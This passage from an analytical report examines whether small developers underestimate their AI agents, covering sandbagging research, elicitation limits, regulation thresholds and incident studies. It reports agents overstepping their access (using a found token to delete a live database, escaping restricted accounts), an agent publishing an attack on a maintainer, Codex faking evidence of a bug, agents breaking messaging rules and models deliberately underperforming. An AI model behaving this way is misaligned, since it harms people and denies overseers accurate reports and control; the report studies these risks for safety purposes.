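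These experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals. The paper tested one team of investigators on ten models, too few to estimate how often investigators would detect sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes newer test models that resist both prompting and further training better than earlier ones.

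A small developer is badly placed to deal with sandbagging. Many rented models can't be fine-tuned by their users, and fine-tuning needs examples of the task done well. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has such examples for an ability no human has. The hobbyist's most practical check is to read the failed runs for signs that the agent gave up without seriously trying. This would also catch ordinary refusals, which probably make her agent underperform in tests much more often than sandbagging does.

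A success is good evidence of ability even if the agent knows it is being tested, because sandbagging weakens only the evidence from failures. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, partly because capable models may guess anyway. They reasoned that if the agent published the app, that would prove the ability either way.

### Everyday use as a test

For the abilities that an agent's job calls for, everyday use can probably replace formal tests. The hobbyist's agent runs every hour, so it completes 500 runs in three weeks, with real tools, a real budget and real problems, at no extra cost. She will learn more from those runs about how well it repairs backups than from any test she could design. Most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* also learn about their agents through everyday use.

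Everyday use is much worse at revealing abilities outside the job. The hobbyist learns of one only if an occasion for it arises, the agent succeeds, and she notices. If these happen with probabilities q, p and r on each run, her chance of learning about the ability within N runs is

1 − (1 − qpr)ᴺ

Suppose that in one run out of 100 the agent reaches the limits of its restricted account and tries to get past them, and that half of these attempts succeed. Over 500 runs, the probability that it gets out at least once is about 92 percent. If the developer reads only one log in 20, she has about a 12 percent chance of seeing an escape. Most likely, the agent has already left its account and she still thinks it can't.

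Everyday use would also miss any ability the job never calls for, because q in the formula is then zero. The startup's customer-service agent might be very good at working out unfamiliar software, but requests for refunds would never reveal it. An attacker might discover it by writing to the agent, or putting instructions on a web page it reads, and asking for things no ordinary customer would. Months of normal use provide little evidence of how the agent would respond to such requests.

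Other abilities stay hidden because the result looks normal. A form with an invented phone number looks like any other completed form, so r is close to zero for anyone who checks only whether the job got done. Restrictions also hide abilities. If a person intervenes after every ten steps, nobody sees what the agent could do in a thousand steps without intervention. A team that removes this limit because the agent has behaved well for a year has not seen how the agent behaves without it.

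Even when everyday use reveals an ability, the builder learns of it only after live use has begun. Some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* reduce this problem by first releasing an agent to their own employees, where mistakes do less harm and experts are available. The hobbyist could similarly have her agent propose commands for a few weeks while she decides which ones to run. That would be safer, and she would read every command. But an agent that has to wait for her approval can't try a hundred variations overnight, so she would see less of what it can do than when it runs alone.

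## Whether the model maker's tests and the law cover what others build

A hobbyist who can't afford the tests needed to rule out an ability may hope the model maker has already run them. The maker has professional evaluators, large token budgets and access to the model before anyone else. If its testers could not get the model to break out of a restricted account, her agent probably can't break out either. On this view, whatever people build on a model stays within limits its maker has already found, and the law does not need to regulate small developers.

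The argument is partly right, since most home-made agents do fall short of the best that professionals can get from the same model. But it protects the hobbyist only if all of the following are true:

- The maker's scaffolds, tools and token budgets got at least as much out of the model as hers do.
- Nobody has found a better method since the tests.
- She has not altered the model in a way that adds to its abilities.
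- She reads the results, and they cover the tasks that matter to her.

The assumption about scaffolds sometimes fails even for the richest companies. Poetiq, a team of six, used Google's model to outperform Google's own high-compute mode. The assumption fails by default when a builder divides the work among several companies' models, because none of those companies has tested the whole system.

The assumption that developers read the maker's report is the easiest to overlook. A maker could test perfectly and publish everything, and the hobbyist still wouldn't know the results if she never opened the report. Even if she did, she couldn't learn from a chapter on biological weapons whether her agent can log in to the other computers in her house.

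### When a test can set an upper limit

A test result normally gives a lower limit on what a model can do, but the reassuring argument depends on an upper limit. To get one, according to Redwood Research, evaluators would have to choose a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws a model plants in a company's code each month. They would then build a similar task, get the model to do as well as it can, and extrapolate from that score to real use.

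A test result is an upper limit on what others can get a model to do only if the testers do at least as well as anyone they stand in for. When the testers stand in for outsiders who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model, Redwood Research calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and be more skilled. Other people may publish better methods, but the contractors can read those papers too.

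The model may also behave differently in real use, either because something there unlocks an ability or because the model held back during the test. Ruling this out takes separate work, which Redwood Research calls *generalization-bounding elicitation*. Training the model on human demonstrations may not be enough, since agents can work differently from people. On one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did.

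By this standard, a large company's red team (testers who act as adversaries) can probably stand in for one hobbyist, but it can't stand in for all of them. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could imitate "the entirety of the ML research community", whose later methods might make an openly released model much more dangerous.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 configurations and 100,000 small developers try one each, all independent and equally promising. By the same n/(n + m) formula that compares long runs with fresh starts, the chance that at least one developer beats the red team is

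100,000 / 101,000 ≈ 99 percent

The chance that any particular developer beats the maker's best test result is 1 in 1,001, and about 100 developers would be expected to beat it. The real number is probably much smaller because professional configurations are better than average, and the formula doesn't show by how much any developer would exceed the maker's result. Even if the maker's tests are a good guide for nearly every developer, a few may still build systems that exceed them.

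Redwood Research proposes to deal with later methods by repeating the tests as scaffolds and training improve. As long as the model stays on the maker's servers, the maker can notice a new ability and respond. This helps a hobbyist who rents her model if the maker repeats the tests and either tells her or restricts the model. With an open-weight model, a repeated test can still produce a warning, but the maker cannot recall downloaded copies.

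A builder who fine-tunes a model can rely even less on the maker's tests, because nobody else has tested the altered model. Zhang and colleagues found that altered models rarely outperform others with similar training compute, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not test agents.

### Whether safety scores carry over to agents

Model makers also publish safety scores, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A builder might expect a model that scores well to stay safe inside her scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with six leading models and four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 runs.

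Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, *map-reduce*, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. Most of the copies never saw the multiple-choice options, so they were answering a different kind of question. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing.

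The question format affected scores more than most of the scaffolds did. Turning multiple-choice safety questions into open-ended ones raised scores by about 5 to 20 points, although Gringras had to grade the two formats by different methods. With the format fixed, a scaffold in which every copy received the full question barely changed the results. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended questions, it gave 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it.

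The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with map-reduce, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately, which a small developer hoped to avoid.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that such questions can reveal how an agent will behave at all. In their example, a model working at an AI company learns that a new version will replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire explains this in a few sentences, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A real agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It would have to work out what the email meant, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself.

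Using a model in a chat differs from using it as an agent in what the model reads, what it can do and whether it sees the results of its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. They think safety training also transfers poorly to agents, because it mostly uses short exchanges and because most scaffolds are outside the maker's control. They call their evidence preliminary, and the usual size of the difference is still unknown.

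Gringras's small effects are compatible with this, because the study placed a questionnaire inside a scaffold. Its version of ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the question's own text. The model used a tool in about a quarter of the logged runs and answered the question directly in the rest. The study shows that a scaffold need not change a model's answers much, but it did not test how the model would act with a shell and a week to work.

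Neither work measured dangerous abilities, and these probably respond differently. A model can show bias or refuse a request in one reply, so a direct question tests much of what the benchmark measures. But a direct question tests almost none of a model's ability to get out of a restricted account, which takes tools and many steps. Even some puzzles need more than one reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised success on an arithmetic game from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent.

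How much a scaffold changes a score probably depends on whether the task needs several steps, rather than on whether the test measures safety or ability. Gringras also included factual questions about AI as a control, and no scaffold significantly lowered those scores. A hobbyist who reads that scaffolds hardly affect safety scores can't conclude from this that hers adds little ability.

### Surprises at the largest companies

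Even the companies with the most evaluators do not always know what to expect from a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI later judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic recognised the ability before any general release, which is consistent with the reassuring argument. But anyone predicting from the trend would have underestimated the model, and a small developer who relies on reports about earlier models could make a similar mistake.

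OpenAI had expected GPT-5.6 Sol to score higher on ARC-AGI-3 than it did. OpenAI's view of the model was more accurate than the public result. A startup that trusted the public result would have underestimated the model, and would have had less reason than OpenAI to question it.

Some surprises are about what a model does rather than what it can do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that had been hypothetical. If a company knew its model could do this but didn't expect it to, it misjudged the model's propensity.

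Small developers have fewer means of finding such things out than the makers do, but they usually get a model after thousands of other people have started using it, and can learn from what those people find. This advantage over the makers is smallest in the first days after a release, when a team as quick as Poetiq may already be using the model.

### Who has to test

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, normally the company that trained the model. Someone who alters a model can become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the alteration uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so an alteration would have to use more than about 6.7 × 10²⁴.

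A builder often does not know how much compute the original model's maker used. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold for her alteration is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as posing "systemic risk", and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The Commission's guidelines treat this as a presumption and leave room to judge case by case whether a change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that few current alterations should reach the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that a builder who reaches it has duties only for her own alteration.

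California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Goodwin, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as falling on the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

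The price that a commenter gave for Byrnes's brain-like AI, about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, gives a rough idea of what it would cost to reach each threshold:

| Threshold | Training operations | Rough cost | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, altering an ordinary model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²² | $22,000 | Yes |
| EU, altering a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | Yes |
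| California, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | 10²⁶ | $67 million | Yes |
| New York, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | 10²⁶ | $67 million | From January 1, 2027 |

A startup could afford enough computing to reach the lowest EU threshold, but is unlikely to do so by accident. Hobbyists mostly fine-tune with far less. The American thresholds are out of reach for any small developer. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a lower threshold, SB 1047. According to the California State Assembly, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned one of the largest models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $20 million at the same price.

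These thresholds measure training compute, so they would miss most of what small developers add. A scaffold uses none, and neither did Ng's repeated layers. Running a model for longer does not count either, however much it costs.

The laws also guarantee too little about the maker's own tests to support the reassuring argument. SB 53 sets no particular standard for testing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large company could fully comply without testing whether its model can escape a restricted account on a home server.

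Moses (2026) confirms in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that as of mid-November no California law required an outside audit or set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and they check whether a company complies with the law, not whether it missed any of its model's abilities.

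Congress could replace much of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government stop a model's release and would override state AI laws.

### What compute thresholds miss

Lawmakers use training compute because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The weakness is that a given level of ability keeps taking less compute to reach. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard that uses the same six benchmarks as Ng's. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The training compute needed did not necessarily fall as fast, because size mainly determines how much hardware it takes to run a model, and a small model may still need a lot of training.

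Puri also estimated how much computing an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images. The estimates are based on real cases, such as a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough for any one of these attacks. This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri concedes is not fully proven.

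Puri's estimates show how poorly computing power separates harmful systems from harmless ones, though the attackers in them know what they are building and so are not examples of developers who underestimate their systems. Every ordinary job that Puri compared with the attacks, such as spam detection, call transcription and protein research, needed more computing than any of the attacks. A limit low enough to catch the attacks would catch the ordinary users as well. Puri accepts that compute limits still help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

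A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives a historical rate at which efficiency doubles every 16 months. After three years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ / 2^(36/16) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

If the compute needed falls 20-fold every year, as in MIRI's central estimate, training would take only 1.25 × 10²² operations and cost about $8,000 at the price used in the table. MIRI's range is very wide, so this estimate is a warning rather than a forecast. California's technology department advises the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

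Testing what systems can do would be a more direct basis for regulation than counting operations. Puri points out that this would take a regulator with real technical skill, that tests go out of date quickly, and that dishonest developers could deliberately make their systems do badly. A law that applied only to systems with dangerous abilities would also require small developers to find out whether their systems had any, and they can't afford the testing.

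### Whether small developers should be exempt

The simplest argument for an exemption is cost. If the law required full tests, many hobbyists would give up their projects, and others would ignore the rule, since no regulator could check all of them. The model maker can test once for all its customers, which is much cheaper than having each customer repeat the tests.

A narrow law is also easier to keep up to date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that requiring large companies to disclose their safety work is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation also favours narrow rules, but worries that companies may come to treat safety reports as a formality. If they do, small developers lose the information that was supposed to make their own tests unnecessary.

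There is a strong case for exempting a hobbyist from testing the model she builds on. The case is weaker for her finished agent, because the model's maker has never seen her tools, prompts or notes file, and the law does not require anyone else to examine them. Still, requiring her to run a full evaluation would be a poor remedy, since she could comply with a weak test and become overconfident. Limiting what the agent can reach would protect her neighbours better.

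## What incidents show, and how to estimate the likelihood

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. One anonymous person ran the agent, using a free scaffold and models that other people had trained. The case is a good test of whether small developers build systems more capable than they realize, and its public record is unusually detailed.

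### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the submission (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib wants a human involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task for beginners to learn from.

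The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an 1,100-word post on its own blog attacking Shambaugh. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent.

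Shambaugh later plotted the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in.

The operator waited six days before coming forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's last post on the case, quotes the operator's account. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

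Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people had reacted badly to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

OpenClaw gives each agent a file called SOUL.md describing its character, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and to champion free speech. The operator did not know when some of these lines were added, so the agent may have written them itself. People usually need elaborate prompts to get a model past its safeguards, but this file was short and in plain English.

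Shambaugh gives three explanations and puts odds on them:

- 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval
- 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it
- 5 percent that a person wrote it and pretended to be an AI

He favours the first because the agent published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. It also apologised afterwards and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to do. But the operator is anonymous and may have invented parts of the story, and the only logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. The 59-hour run is good evidence that a program did the work, but weaker evidence that nobody directed it, since the operator could have sent it a message at any time. Another general reason for doubt, noted by 404 Media, is that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, turned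 out to contain a lot of human activity.

### Known abilities left unsupervised

If a person wrote the attack, the case is not evidence of what an agent can do. If the operator ordered an agent to write it, the operator knew the agent could. Only the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely, that the agent wrote it without being told to, is consistent with a system more capable than its builder realized.

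Even then, the operator knew about most of the abilities involved. The operator had asked for a blog and given the agent the means to publish on it, and anyone who has used a chatbot knows that it can write an argument. But the operator may never have considered that the agent could combine these abilities to research a stranger and publish an attack that many readers would find convincing. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such things when used through their own websites, so someone who knew models only from chat might well not have expected an agent to do it.

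However, the three conditions apply only to abilities that would change what the builder does if the builder knew of them, and this operator kept the agent running for days after finding out. The operator probably misjudged the agent's tendencies, and mostly was not watching what it did. The blog was supposed to let the operator follow the agent's work, but the operator did not read the attack before it was posted.

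The case suggests a third view, different from Alfour's and Byrnes's, that small developers are dangerous mainly because they leave agents with well-known abilities unsupervised. An agent that can write, publish, delete files and send money can do serious harm without any hidden abilities.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 reports of incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept the 199 that were caused by an agent's own action and could feasibly be recreated. In 72 of these, the agent did real harm outside a test or demonstration. In 62 of those 72, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task.

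Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 incidents offline with artificial data. For nearly every incident, they also made a copy that was identical except that it lacked the hazard identified as the cause in the report. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1 percent without it. When the agent had to ask a user to confirm its actions, none of the models did any harm. That user was a program that approved only actions requested in the task, so the result shows what attentive supervision can achieve, and a tired hobbyist would approve more than the program did.

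Supervision can also fail when it consists only of written rules. Wang and colleagues gave groups of agents access to a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and made the task impossible for half of each group. In one version, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents with an impossible task posted on the board.

One objection to the third view is that incident reports would favour it even if it were false, because a deleted database is easy to notice, while nobody can report an ability that hasn't been discovered. The reports are therefore good evidence that known abilities cause harm, but much weaker evidence that unknown ones are rare.

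### Sorting the incidents of 2026

Two kinds of incident must be excluded before the rest can be used as evidence of what builders know about their systems. The first is the ordinary security leak. Moltbook's founder left its database open to anyone on the internet, but the cause was a wrong setting, unrelated to what an AI system could do. The second is the attack by an outsider, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page for an agent to follow. The outsider supplies the goal, and the attack usually shows that the agent trusted the wrong text. Excluding these incidents can lose useful evidence, because an attacker may occasionally reveal an ability the builder had not known about.

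The table covers five of the remaining incidents, each involving agents run by individuals or small organizations. Reports rarely state what the builder believed beforehand, so the third column is a judgement.

| Incident | What the agent did | What the builder probably misjudged | Meets the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Published an attack on a maintainer | What it would do unasked | No |
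| PocketOS | Deleted the live database | What it could reach | Probably |
| An OpenClaw email assistant | Deleted more than 200 emails | Whether it would keep to an instruction | No |
| DataTalks.Club | Removed the organization's live systems | Whether it would choose the right target | No |
| A cryptocurrency agent | Transferred $441,000 | Whether it would get the amount right | No |

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with its login details. While searching files unrelated to its task, it found a token that gave access to the company's cloud account, and it used the token to delete the volume containing the live database.

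PocketOS presumably thought that an agent on a test system could not touch live data. If so, it was wrong about what its system could do and did not find out in time. The incident is limited as evidence about developers, though, because PocketOS was using a commercial agent, not one it had built. The surprise was also that a forgotten token gave the agent access. It was already clear that a coding agent with the right credentials can delete a storage volume.

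The other cases don't meet the second condition. The email assistant's user knew it could delete messages and had told it only to suggest deletions. The assistant lost that instruction when it summarized its earlier text to save space. At DataTalks.Club, Claude Code ran a command whose purpose is to destroy cloud systems. The cryptocurrency agent was less capable than its owner thought, because it mistook the unit of the amount. Wang and colleagues reproduced that error with a small older model, but not with the five current ones.

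The 2025 Replit case, in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, may be the same kind of case as PocketOS. Wang and colleagues recreated it in a project whose automated tests used the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran the tests to check a bug fix wiped the live records. Current models wiped them in about half of the runs with this setup, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests had a temporary database. A builder who does not know that the tests use live data has misjudged what the agent can do, even if the agent behaves as expected.

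In each of these incidents, the model used only skills that someone had already seen in it. When builders misjudged what a system could do, they were wrong about what it had access to. A hobbyist can easily check for unexpected access by searching her server for passwords and tokens that the agent's account can read.

The published totals are larger but harder to interpret. Among the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues kept, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, including cases that companies found in their own tests, or about seven times as many per month. If the number of agents in use also grew sevenfold, the risk per agent did not change.

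News reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two other records conflicted with their own sources. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events since 2022. In 92 of them, a system failed without any adversary, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

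*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched for incidents that never reach the news, using screenshots and chat links that people had posted on X. It analysed 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 incidents in which an AI system seemed to pursue goals its user did not share, or to hide what it was doing. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole increase.

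None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic. They mostly concern tendencies, such as ignoring instructions or lying to users, so they provide little evidence about unknown abilities. Dividing 698 by 183,420 would not give a failure rate, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts containing words related to scheming. Their method also depends on users noticing the behaviour and posting about it, so an agent that nobody watches would rarely appear in the data.

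### Builders who overrate their systems

Small developers also make the opposite mistake of overestimating AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

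The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the real gain is larger, because programmers who expected the most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

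People may still overrate the gain, but this is less certain. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and 3 times as fast. They also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the programmers in the trial were slower with AI. This contrast is a reason for caution about the workers' estimates, although the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value.

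METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

These studies measured how much AI helps a person, which is only indirect evidence about how well people judge an agent. The programmer Dan Luu provides more direct evidence in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He tested "caveman mode", a popular add-on that makes a model write in clipped phrases and supposedly cuts token use by up to 75 percent. After two runs of one programming task, the average cost was $12.45 with the add-on and $40.38 without it, a saving of 69 percent. After 50 runs, the saving was 26 percent. On two other tasks, the results were probably slightly worse with the add-on. A hobbyist who stopped after two runs would have greatly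 overestimated how much she had improved her agent.

Agents can also mislead their builders directly. Luu once asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and to prove it with a video. The video was convincing, but Codex had recorded it in a setup it had built to produce a fake bug.

A builder can overrate an agent at one task and underrate it at another. The hobbyist may think her agent repairs backups better than it does, because she hopes it does and checks only casually, and still have no idea whether it can get out of its account. Ries (2026) argues in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk* that people who let AI write their software come to feel that they understand it, although they have never read the code. Such a builder would see little reason to test the software for anything else. Overconfidence therefore makes a builder less likely to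 underestimate an agent at its main job, but does little to reveal its other abilities.

### A formula for the number of cases

The expected number of cases in a year is

E = N × g × m

N is the number of small developers with an agent in use, g is the share of them whose system gains a serious ability beyond what is known, and m is the share of that group who don't notice the ability until the system is in use.

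An ability can be "beyond what is known" in two senses. In the strict sense, nobody has shown it in that model before. In the loose sense, which the three conditions use, the builder does not know of it, even if others do. The main views disagree mostly about the strict sense.

This table shows how the formula works with invented numbers. It uses the strict sense, with N = 300,000 and m = 0.5 throughout.

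| View | Invented value of g | Expected cases per year | Chance for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have a large overhang (Alfour) | 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Models have a small overhang (his critics) | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| A small group finds a new algorithm (Byrnes) | 1 in 100 million | 0.0015 | 1 in 200 million |

Byrnes's row looks negligible, but a single case of the kind he describes could matter more than all the others together. N is also a poor fit for his view, because hardly any of the 300,000 would be looking for new algorithms. His argument is about a few research groups, each with a much higher chance than the one in the table.

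The unsupervised-use view has no row because it takes no position on g. Its supporters would do a different calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 percent of the 300,000 developers leave an agent unsupervised with powerful access, and that 1 percent of those agents do serious harm in a year with abilities everyone knows about. That gives

300,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 600

incidents. This is four times as many as Alfour's row gives, and not all of his cases would do harm. With these numbers, supervision would deserve more effort than the search for hidden abilities even if Alfour were right about the overhang.

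In the loose sense, g is far larger. If 1 developer in 20 had a system with a serious ability that was new to them, and half of those developers missed it, there would be 7,500 cases a year. Alfour and his critics could agree on this number because it does not depend on the size of the overhang. PocketOS would count as a case only in this loose sense.

### Why cases would come in clusters

The formula gives an average, but the actual number could vary a lot from year to year because many small developers use the same few models and scaffolds. If a new model has an ability that a popular scaffold draws out, everyone who combines the two gets that ability at about the same time.

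Mistakes already cluster in this way. In September 2026, the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had accessed government health portals. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident and tested five models from four companies on it. In 14 of 15 runs, the models used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area. They did this in none of the 30 runs of the comparison versions.

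New OpenClaw agents also start with the same default SOUL.md, which encourages them to have opinions and to try to solve problems before asking. If Shambaugh is right that such a file can lead to an attack on a stranger, many operators started with some of the instructions that could contribute to one. A new model can also remove a problem from many agents at once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the reported mistake in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had.

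Clustering changes what a quiet year means. Suppose cases come in groups of c developers, and the groups arise independently of one another. The chance of a year with no cases at all is then

e^(−E/c)

If E = 150 and every case is independent (c = 1), a year without cases is practically impossible. If the average stays the same but cases come in groups of 500, there are on average 0.3 groups a year, and the chance of a year without cases is e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent. Several such years in a row would therefore not prove Alfour wrong. When a group did appear, about 500 developers would have the same unnoticed ability at once.

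Clusters might also be easier to discover. If one developer in the group notices the ability and posts a warning, the other 499 can check their own systems. This works only if they read the warning and recognize that it applies to them.

### Which numbers anyone has measured

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) cites a count of over 220,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet, which is some evidence about N. The count leaves out instances behind a firewall and agents built on other scaffolds, so the number of home-made agents is probably higher. But one person can run several instances, and many people install OpenClaw without changing much, so the number of developers who build something of their own could be lower.

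There are only hints about the value of m. A quarter of the companies in the *AlphaEval* survey had no explicit criteria for evaluating their AI products, which suggests that many small developers would miss an ability outside the agent's job. Organizations with far more staff also miss things. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, sources said that OpenAI took a week to notice what its agent was doing. Scientific American reports that agents tested by AISI behaved in more severe ways than the institute had anticipated. Both examples concern behaviour rather than ability, but a hobbyist who reads one log in twenty is unlikely to notice more than these organizations did.

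Nobody has measured g, the factor on which the views differ most. Leaderboards list successes that builders were aiming for, and incident databases list harms that somebody noticed. Neither includes the ordinary agents that gained nothing, so neither can show what share of agents gained something.

E can't be estimated reliably from incidents, because no one knows what share of all cases, v, does visible harm and gets reported. E is the number of reported cases divided by v. Suppose PocketOS were the only reported case in a year, counting in the loose sense. There would have been 10 cases if one in ten came to light, and 10,000 if one in 10,000 did.

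Someone could measure g directly by choosing small developers at random, asking what they think their agents can do, and then testing the agents. If g were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 agents would contain at least one case 95 percent of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that g is lower. At the earlier estimate of about $900 per agent, testing all 3,000 for three abilities would cost about $2.7 million. The result would cover only those three abilities, and only if they appear in runs of 2.5 million tokens. Distinguishing a g of 1 in 100,000 from zero would take 300,000 agents and cost about $270 million.
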